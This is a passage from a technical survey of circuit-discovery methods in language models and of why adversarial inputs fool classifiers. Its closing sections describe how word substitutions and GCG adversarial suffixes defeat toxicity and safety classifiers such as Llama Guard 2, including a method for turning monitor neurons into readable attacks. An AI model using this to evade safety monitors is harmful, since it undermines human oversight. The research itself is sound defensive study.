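The remaining circuit runs from x through f0 to the output and gives 5 instead of 7. Each removal changed the output by at most 1, but together the removals leave half the total effect unexplained, because the threshold applies to each removal separately.

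Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that researchers had already traced by hand. In one, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges for this task. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings, however. On tiny transformers built to run known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced the values on removed edges with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from another input. On the task about Mary and John, it missed the negative name movers when it measured the logit difference, because removing these heads increases that difference. Even with KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds. Redundant edges are also a problem, because if two edges carry the same signal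 and either is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

### Estimating every patch from a gradient

ACDC needs a new run for each edge. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects of all patches together from a gradient. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

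estimated effect = (u's source output − u's base output) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to v's input)

The method uses one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass through the base run, which computes the gradients at all components. The number of passes does not depend on how many edges the model has.

In the small network, f1 receives an input of 6 in the base run, where its gradient is 1. The source value from f0 is 2 lower than the base value, so attribution patching predicts a change of −2 for the path through f1. The true change is −1, because f1's output stops changing once its input falls to 5. Attribution patching also predicts −2 for f0's direct path to the output, which is correct. It therefore ranks the two paths as equally important, although the direct path has twice the effect.

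The estimate can also miss an effect entirely. If we swap the base and source inputs, f1 receives 3 in the base run, where its gradient is zero. The predicted effect of changing both of f1's inputs is then 0, but the true effect is +1.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned the estimate into a search method by scoring every edge and keeping those with the highest scores. The gradient method matched circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, and worse on the third.

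Attribution patching succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. In a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions, the estimated effects explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large on average. For the most overestimated edges, Syed and colleagues moved each signal gradually from its base value to its source value. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, as it does in f1. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

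Attribution patching also can't use KL divergence as its measure. The divergence between the base run and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero for every edge.

### Averaging gradients along the way

Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding the important parts of an input, reduces these problems by averaging the gradient at several points between the base and source values. In the small network, the signal from f0 moves f1's input from 6 to 4. The gradient is 1 between 6 and 5 and 0 between 5 and 4, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × −2 = −1, which is exactly right.

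Doing this separately for each component takes a lot of compute. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the two prompts' input vectors in several proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients for all edges. They found five blends sufficient, so their method, EAP-IG, takes about five times as much compute as plain attribution patching. Its results differ from those of integrating at the component. In the small network, moving the whole input from 2 to 1 takes f1's input from 6 to 3, and the gradient is 1 over only a third of that range. With many blends, the estimate therefore approaches −0.67 rather than −1.

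Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG by measuring how faithful its circuits were. A circuit is faithful if the model behaves the same when all edges outside the circuit carry source values. They scored faithfulness like recovery, so 1 means the circuit performs as well as the whole model. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those of plain attribution patching. The difference was largest when the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Plain attribution patching missed the edge from the input to the first MLP layer and found no working circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges.

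On the task about Mary and John, though, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while those from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates of individual effects weren't consistently more accurate than those of plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues attribute EAP-IG's better circuits to how it ranks the few most important edges.

### The second-order correction

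A gradient describes a straight line, and much of the error comes from the curvature it ignores. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. If a is a component's base activation, δ the source value minus the base value and M the output measure, then

effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to a. It would be enormous for a large activation, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which takes one more backward pass to compute. For example, if M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 3 to 1, the true effect is 1 − 9 = −8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so attribution patching predicts 6 × (−2) = −12. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4 and gives exactly −8. The correction wouldn't help in the small network, because f1 is straight on both sides of a sharp bend, so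 its second derivative is zero at the base value.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that matters (r = 0.04), and corrections based on the activation function's curvature made the estimates much worse.

For large patches, the method divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The second and third tasks are completing year ranges and recalling facts.

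| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
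| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive |

The five-step correction and integrated gradients each take 10 backward passes per head here, but integrated gradients would have needed about 25 days on one GPU for each task with Llama. The correction works very well on some tasks and barely helps on others. In Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single step more than doubled the error.

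Researchers can also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. In GPT-2, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest effect on the task about Mary and John, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

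The curvature term that the gradient estimate ignores grows with the square of δ. Zhang and Wang worked mainly with prompts that differ in a single token, but a jailbreak usually differs from the plain request in many tokens. Gradient estimates for jailbreak pairs could therefore be much less reliable than the table suggests.

### Judging the circuits a search finds

Early comparisons scored a search by how much its circuits overlapped with those people had found by hand, but the hand-found circuits may be incomplete or contain unnecessary edges. Overlap also predicts a circuit's behaviour poorly. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", and found a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only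 0.2 on the category task.

Newer benchmarks score faithfulness directly. *MIB* (2025) has a public leaderboard, and its test set is private so that researchers can't tune a method to the test examples. It measures the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, rather than judging a single circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several search methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark.

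In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the better of two circuits has the higher faithfulness score. They ran each of four search methods 30 times per task, keeping every circuit the same size as the published one. The fourth method, Edge-SP, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. The table shows the average percentage of held-out prompts that a circuit answered correctly. A correct answer is any valid later year in the years task and the full model's answer in the other two tasks.

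| Task | Published circuit | Attribution patching | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Years | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Python descriptions | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |

No method is best in every case, and the published circuit for Python descriptions is a poor standard for judging others. Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits found by the same method. Across these tasks and one on acronyms, the circuit with the better KL-based faithfulness score had the worse held-out performance in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

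The researchers attribute the circuit's wrong preferences to the replaced signals. Components inside the circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and unfamiliar inputs can make a good circuit work badly. To test this explanation, they selected 100 clear cases and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. This reversed the wrong preference in 96 cases, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of outside signals was enough.

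When the replacements came from other prompts, the wrongly preferred circuits were only about 1 to 2 percentage points worse on average, which makes the problem less serious than it first appears. The held-out test also isn't a neutral standard, because it too replaces the outside signals. Still, a small difference in faithfulness is a weak reason to prefer one circuit over another.

### Circuits made of dictionary features

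A fast search makes it possible to use dictionary features instead of heads as the components of a circuit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this in Pythia-70M, a small language model, with a sparse autoencoder for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. They rewrite each activation x as

x = sum of active features + constant + error

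Including the reconstruction error keeps the sum equal to x, so the model behaves exactly as before. Each feature and each error term at each token position becomes a node that researchers can patch. The search then has four steps:

1. Run the model on a base and a source prompt, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and store the strength of every feature and the value of every error term.
2. Estimate each node's effect on the output measure, here the preference for "are" over "is", by integrated gradients with 10 steps.
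3. Keep the nodes whose effects exceed a threshold.
4. Estimate each edge by multiplying three quantities: the upstream node's change between the prompts, the downstream node's sensitivity to it and the output's sensitivity to the downstream node. Keep the edges above a second threshold. For edges between residual streams in neighbouring layers, first subtract the effects that pass through the attention or MLP nodes in between.

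For prompts with a fixed structure, they average a feature's effects at each position over many examples. For other text, they add up the feature's effects at all positions before averaging over examples.

Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. They measured faithfulness by setting all nodes outside the circuit to their average values and checking how much of the model's performance survived. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. They measured completeness by disabling the circuit and checking what the rest of the model could still do. Disabling a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be disabled for the same effect.

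The comparison favours features, since a single error node can contain everything the dictionary missed at that point. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. The readable diagrams are also much less faithful than the large circuits. Marks and colleagues drew a circuit with 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some of its features recognise whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the end of the clause. The circuit makes sense, but its faithfulness is only 0.21.

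Neurons may also be a better basis than this experiment suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be sparse without a dictionary.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender.

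The researchers found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions and inspected each feature by hand, using passages that activated it and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and disabled them. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of outputs that match the person's gender, so 50 percent means the classifier doesn't use gender.

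| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features disabled | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Then retrained on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons disabled | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data. Because the researchers couldn't interpret the neurons, they chose the 55 neurons using the balanced labels, but this still worked much less well.

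Sam Marks later called for this kind of test in the debate over Google DeepMind's negative results. But the researchers had created the gender problem themselves, so they knew what an unwanted feature might look like. An unexpected cue would be harder to recognise, especially if it appeared in an error node.

### Building an attribution graph

Feature circuits compare two prompts or average over a dataset. An attribution graph instead explains the output on a single prompt. Anthropic researchers introduced these graphs in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, using transcoders in place of the MLP layers. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the method to Gemma-3-4B, which reads both images and text. They construct a graph as follows:

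1. Train a transcoder for each MLP layer.
2. Run the prompt and store the attention patterns, the scaling factors of the normalisation steps and the strengths of the active features. Store each transcoder's error too, meaning the difference between its output and the real MLP output.
3. Hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at these values, so that the connections between transcoder features are linear.
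4. Make a node for each input token, active feature, error and likely output token, and calculate the edges between them.

An edge from feature s to a later feature t has the value

edge = strength of s × (direction s writes, carried through the fixed network) · (direction t reads)

The last two factors form a fixed linear weight. Suppose s has strength 2 and writes the direction (0.6, 0.8), while t reads (1, −0.5). If both are at the same token and nothing between them alters the signal, the weight is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the edge is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If t is at a later token and an attention head copies the signal there with attention weight 0.5, the edge is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Apart from constants, the edges into t add up to the score that determines t's strength.

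The graph's edges measure direct effects, as path patching does, but without a source run. Such graphs therefore suit jailbreaks, which seldom have a matching prompt, and Anthropic used one to study a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, without a source run for comparison, the graph includes everything that contributed to an answer, even features that would have been just as active if the model had refused.

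*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software for building graphs with cross-layer transcoders. With ordinary transcoders, the same concept often appears as a separate feature in successive layers, filling the graph with near-duplicates. Cross-layer transcoders give smaller graphs but take more compute to train. Anthropic has released open-source tools for building the graphs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring them, reports that researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work.

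### Pruning and testing a graph

Raw attribution graphs are too large to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, note that a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically activates 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced reader needs about two hours per prompt. To simplify the graphs, researchers first discard nodes and edges with little influence on the output, then group features with similar roles into supernodes.

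Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping by running each feature on a few related prompts. They put a feature in the "Texas" group if it responds most strongly to "Texas" on every prompt, and in the "Say (Austin)" group if it is active on small words just before "Austin". For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. These features carried about 53 percent of the influence from input to output, compared with 30 percent for the 21 features in a graph that people had labelled by hand.

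An edge describes the model with its attention patterns fixed, so researchers have to test the graph by changing features in the running model. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one state, city and capital, strengthened those for another, and let attention respond normally. As controls, they altered random features from the same layers, or the features with the most influence in the graph regardless of their labels. The table shows how often the answer changed to the intended one:

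| Question | Grouped features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These results support the labels, but they are weaker evidence of the route the model takes to its answer. For each swap, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and counted the best. One combination changed only the answer features, and strengthening "Austin" could make the model output "Austin" even if it didn't normally get there through "Texas".

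Yang and colleagues also changed features and observed the output, but in a model whose MLP layers they had replaced with transcoders. This is weaker evidence about the original model, because the modified one can behave differently.

### Missing attention and error nodes

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why it attended to that position. In the invented example, the attention weight of 0.5 is taken as given. This matters when the failure comes from the attention pattern. In Merullo and colleagues' task about coloured objects, for example, a graph would show right and wrong colours reaching the output without explaining why the heads failed to favour the right one.

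Draye and colleagues name attention attribution as an important next step and point to 2025 work on it by Kamath and colleagues. The calculation is possible because the score a head gives an earlier position is a product of a query and a key. If both are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

attention score = sum over pairs of (strength of feature i at the later position × strength of feature j at the earlier position × a fixed weight for the pair)

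With 50 active features at each position, one head has 2,500 terms for each pair of positions. Softmax then compares the scores of all positions, so a full explanation also has to cover why the other positions scored lower.

The other gap is that influence passing through error nodes can't be traced back to its source. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the dictionary explains where the error came from. In graphs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues found that about 95 percent of the influence-weighted inputs to nodes came from sources other than errors, but only about 80 percent of the influence from input to output avoided error nodes entirely. The losses accumulate along a path, so if each step loses 5 percent, four steps lose about 19 percent. The loss could be larger for unusual inputs such as adversarial suffixes, which dictionaries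 may reconstruct poorly.

### Choosing a method

Exact patching is preferable when there are few enough candidates to test them all. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 100 pairs of prompts takes 14,400 patched runs, so there is little reason to accept the errors of a gradient estimate. For edges, neurons or dictionary features, there are usually tens of thousands of candidates or more. A gradient search can then produce a shortlist, preferably with integrated gradients or the second-order correction, and exact patching can check it. Some low-scoring components are worth patching too, because the search may have missed an important one.

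Attribution graphs are most useful when no good source prompt exists or when researchers want to know what a signal represents. They are best used to generate hypotheses, and a graph is less trustworthy when a large share of the influence passes through error nodes. If the failure might lie in where the model attends, patching or attention knockout are better starting points, because an attribution graph holds the attention pattern fixed.

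## Why adversarial inputs fool classifiers

Researchers have used superposition and circuits to explain why small changes to an input can fool a classifier. If a network stores features in overlapping directions (superposition), an attacker can change one feature by changing others, which could make networks vulnerable in general. Circuit studies instead look in a particular trained classifier for the attention heads or neurons through which an attack affects the output.

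### Pushing one feature through another

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "toaster" by the direction t = (1, 0) and "stripes" by s = (0.6, 0.8). Later layers read the strength of "toaster" from the dot product of t with the activation h. Adding a small amount ε of stripes changes this reading to

t · (h + εs) = t · h + ε(t · s) = t · h + 0.6ε

Stripes of strength 0.5 therefore raise the toaster reading by 0.3, although the image looks no more like a toaster. If the two directions were perpendicular, t · s would be zero and the stripes would not change the reading.

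A network can filter out small interference of this kind, for example by ignoring toaster readings below 0.4. But an attacker can push on several features together. If "grass" has the direction g = (0.6, −0.8), adding 0.5 of stripes and 0.5 of grass gives

0.5s + 0.5g = (0.6, 0)

The vertical parts cancel, leaving exactly the activation that a toaster feature would produce at strength 0.6. Ordinary images seldom contain the right combination of unrelated features, but an attacker can search for it.

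Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the most efficient attack on a simple linear classifier. Each class i has a direction v_i, and the input contains some amount of evidence for each class. To move the answer from class A to class B with the smallest total change, the attacker should change the evidence for class i in proportion to

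v_i · (v_B − v_A)

As an invented example, take five classes whose directions form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. The correct answer is the class with the most evidence, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The table shows an attack that follows the formula:

| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
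| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.49 | −0.11 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.19 |

The input still contains far more evidence for A than for any other class, but the classifier outputs B. The largest changes are to C and E, which are neither the original class nor the target. This may be why adversarial changes to an image look like noise. If the five directions were perpendicular, the classifier would output B only when the input contained more evidence for B than for A, and B would then be the correct answer.

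### What toy networks show

Elhage and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on the small networks they had built to study superposition. They directly calculated the most damaging changes to the inputs, limiting each change to 10 percent of an average input's length. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues were still hesitant to apply the result to real networks, because convincing explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition already existed.

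Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made a stronger claim. They trained 30 networks to store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active, because rarer features lead to more superposition. With the same kind of attack as in 2022, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. With an ordinary gradient-based attack, vulnerability also rose overall with features per dimension, but dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs.

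They then tested the reverse direction with adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. This reduced both vulnerability and superposition. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the one without adversarial training had about twice as much average overlap between features. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

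These are interventions, but the first changed how often features were active, which affects the test inputs as well as superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made networks with more superposition look less vulnerable, not more. The adversarially trained networks also support their interpretation, because superposition varied in those networks while the data stayed the same.

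Stevinson and colleagues ran more direct controls. Their networks had to identify the class with the most evidence after compressing the input through a narrow layer.

- When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no successes.
- When they kept the layer's width fixed and added classes, the networks became less robust.
- When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes left the evidence for that class alone.

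The attacks that a standard gradient search found also matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. Together, these results show that overlap is enough to make a small network vulnerable. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution that the first control doesn't show what would happen if a network kept more features than dimensions, because it removed the overlap by giving the network as many dimensions as classes.

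The theory could also explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. Networks tend to arrange features that occur together so that those features interfere less with each other. Strong correlations in the data should therefore lead separately trained networks to similar arrangements, with similar weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues found that 5 percent of attacks transferred between networks when the features were independent, compared with 33 percent when features occurred in pairs and 98 percent when correlations linked all of them.

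### Weaker evidence from image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so researchers measure superposition indirectly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 image classifiers that had received different amounts of adversarial training. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has ruled out other reasons for the better reconstruction.

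Attacked images also activated more dictionary features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 features under a strong attack that takes many small steps, but barely changed under a one-step attack. The increase fits the theory that attacks exploit interference, but a dictionary might activate many features simply because an attacked image produces unfamiliar activations. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness.

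Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect every class, including those it did not target. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also suppressed "horse" and promoted "ship". On CIFAR-10 (ten classes), the correlation between predicted and actual effects fell from 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes), it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

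This pattern also appears without the narrow layer. In ordinary vision transformers, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Both experiments show that overlap shapes attacks when the network has few dimensions, but not that overlap is why the attacks succeed. Shi and colleagues report that the vision transformers' robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly the same as the added layer became wider. If overlap in that layer were the main weakness, widening it should have helped. Earlier layers could still contain harmful overlap, but testing this would require finding their features first.

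### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, we might expect adversarial training always to reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from the activations of a sparse autoencoder. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activation, the effective number of features is

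F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the known values in toy networks.

The effect of adversarial training on the effective number of features depended on the difficulty of the task and the size of the network. The number as much as doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60 percent with ten. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number of features in the last layers grew up to fourfold.

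Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it has to keep fewer, less entangled features. They leave several results unexplained, including cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

This contradicts the simple prediction, but not the toy experiments. A network could store more features and still become more robust if it arranged them so that their overlaps did less harm, as Gorton and Lewis's results suggest. The two studies also used different data and different measures for ResNet-18, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoders work. Bereska and colleagues don't claim to have settled the causal question, since adversarial training changes much else in a network besides superposition.

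### Explanations without superposition

High dimensionality can make even a simple classifier vulnerable. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and a classifier's score is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. With 100 pixels, the same change per pixel would raise it by only 0.01. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear explanation in 2015, and it assumes nothing about how a network stores features.

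*The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) supports a link between image size and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. On one of its datasets, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool a classifier fell about 15-fold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The study does not establish whether this comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks themselves.

Another explanation, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, is that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the right label but are easy to change without a person noticing. The best evidence for it is an experiment in which they altered images to fool a classifier, labelled them with the wrong answers it gave, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis reply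 that attacks made of interfering features would contain such information too.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists further possible causes, including weight matrices that greatly amplify certain directions. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes a theory in which the boundaries between classes tilt so that they pass close to the data in directions where the data hardly varies. In a related theory, networks are reliable on natural inputs and fail only on unnatural ones they have never encountered. That can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have also found adversarial examples among natural-looking inputs.

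Several of these explanations could be true of the same network. In Stevinson and colleagues' view, linearity lets an attacker find harmful changes by following the gradient, and overlap between features determines which changes are harmful. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. The evidence seems to support no more than that, and it is too early to call superposition the main cause in large networks.

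### An early circuit study: acronyms in GPT-2

A general theory doesn't identify which component fails in a given classifier. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo tried to locate such a component in GPT-2 small in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The model had to complete three-letter acronyms, for example by predicting "O" after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". Their earlier paper, *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), studied how the model does this.

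Researchers first replaced the output of each attention head with its value from a prompt that had a different third word. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10, which attend to the third word and copy its first letter, mattered most. An automated search that changed only the third word then produced 1,000 prompts on which the model chose the wrong letter. Words beginning with A were about six times as common among these prompts as in the original data, and words beginning with S were about three times as common.

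To find the source of the errors, they calculated how much each head's output directly raised or lowered the score of the correct letter. All three heads lowered it on the prompts with A, but head 10.10 lowered it by far the most. On words beginning with A or S, head 10.10 promoted the letter Q.

The study narrows the failure to one head and a specific wrong answer, but the evidence is weaker than a patching result because García-Carrasco and colleagues used patching only to find the circuit. They didn't test whether changing head 10.10 on the failing prompts would restore the correct letter, and an earlier component could have sent that head a misleading signal. The prompts also differ from typical adversarial examples because replacing the third word often changes the correct answer.

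### Removing heads from toxicity classifiers

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, intervened on failing inputs. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxic text in Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups. They then attacked the classifiers by replacing words. In one case, changing "observations" to "terms" in an insult made a classifier label it non-toxic.

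They kept the successful attacks, so accuracy on these texts started near zero, and set the output of one head at a time to zero. They also tested Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy on attacked texts they recovered:

| Classifier and dataset | Most effective head | Gain from removing it | Gain from removing five heads |
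|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 9.5 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 6.1 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 9.5 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 6.1 | 23.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | 1.29 | 37.3 | 40.2 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, heads chosen on half of the attacked texts worked as well on the other half, to within one percentage point. On Jigsaw's natural mix of comments, removing the top two heads lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points for BERT and 0.6 for RoBERTa.

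These numbers make the heads look like a weakness that can be removed almost for free. But on Jigsaw, the most effective heads were also the most important ones for classifying ordinary comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga concluded that they detect toxicity, and tested this by changing the share of toxic texts. For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, removing the top two heads had these effects, in percentage points:

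| Share of toxic texts | Loss on ordinary texts | Gain on attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 87.1 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 67.6 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 48.6 |
| 70% | 27.9 | 29.6 |
| 90% | 36.9 | 9.9 |

This suggests a less favorable explanation for the 70.4-point gain. Only 7.9 percent of the attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic, so most successful attacks made the classifier flag a harmless comment. A classifier that has lost its toxicity detector labels more comments harmless, which corrects those errors whether or not the head had anything to do with the attack. This helps much less with toxic comments disguised as harmless ones, which are a more serious problem for moderation.

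The gains also differed by the group mentioned in the text. For BERT on Jigsaw, removing two heads recovered 57.5 points on attacked comments that mention white people and 49.7 on those that mention Black people. Some groups had gains of 90 points or more, but with fewer than 30 examples. On ToxiGen, gains ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these gaps as unequal vulnerability. The gaps may also reflect different shares of toxic texts in each group, since that share strongly affects the results.

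In Llama Guard 2, the ten most important heads for ordinary texts were all in layers 7 to 14, and none was among the ten whose removal helped most against attacks. Four of the five heads whose removal helped most were in the first two layers. This looks more like a separate weakness than the Jigsaw results do, but Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure how much removing these heads harms accuracy on ordinary texts. They suggest that the vulnerable heads are closer to the input in larger models. This is speculative, because there are only three models and they also differ in design and training.

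### A signal that starts in the MLP layers

Because Furniturewala and Zubiaga removed only attention heads, their method couldn't show whether an attack's signal first arose in an MLP layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (2026) examined both kinds of component in four safety classifiers from the BERT family. The attacks were adversarial suffixes produced with GCG. Activation patching and attribution patching revealed the same two stages in all four classifiers:

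1. The adversarial signal forms in early MLP layers at the positions of the suffix.
2. It then spreads to the other positions through the attention keys of the suffix tokens.

In the BERT-family classifiers, attention spreads a signal that the MLP layers have already formed. The emphasis is different in work on chat models, where Ben-Tov and colleagues explained the success of adversarial suffixes by how the suffixes capture attention.

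Separately optimised suffixes also converged on a small set of MLP neurons with understandable meanings. The researchers used these meanings to write readable adversarial examples, which fooled NemoGuard safety classifiers about ten times as large. This is evidence that the neurons represent something the classifiers rely on, because labels that were merely plausible would probably not have led to attacks that work on other models.

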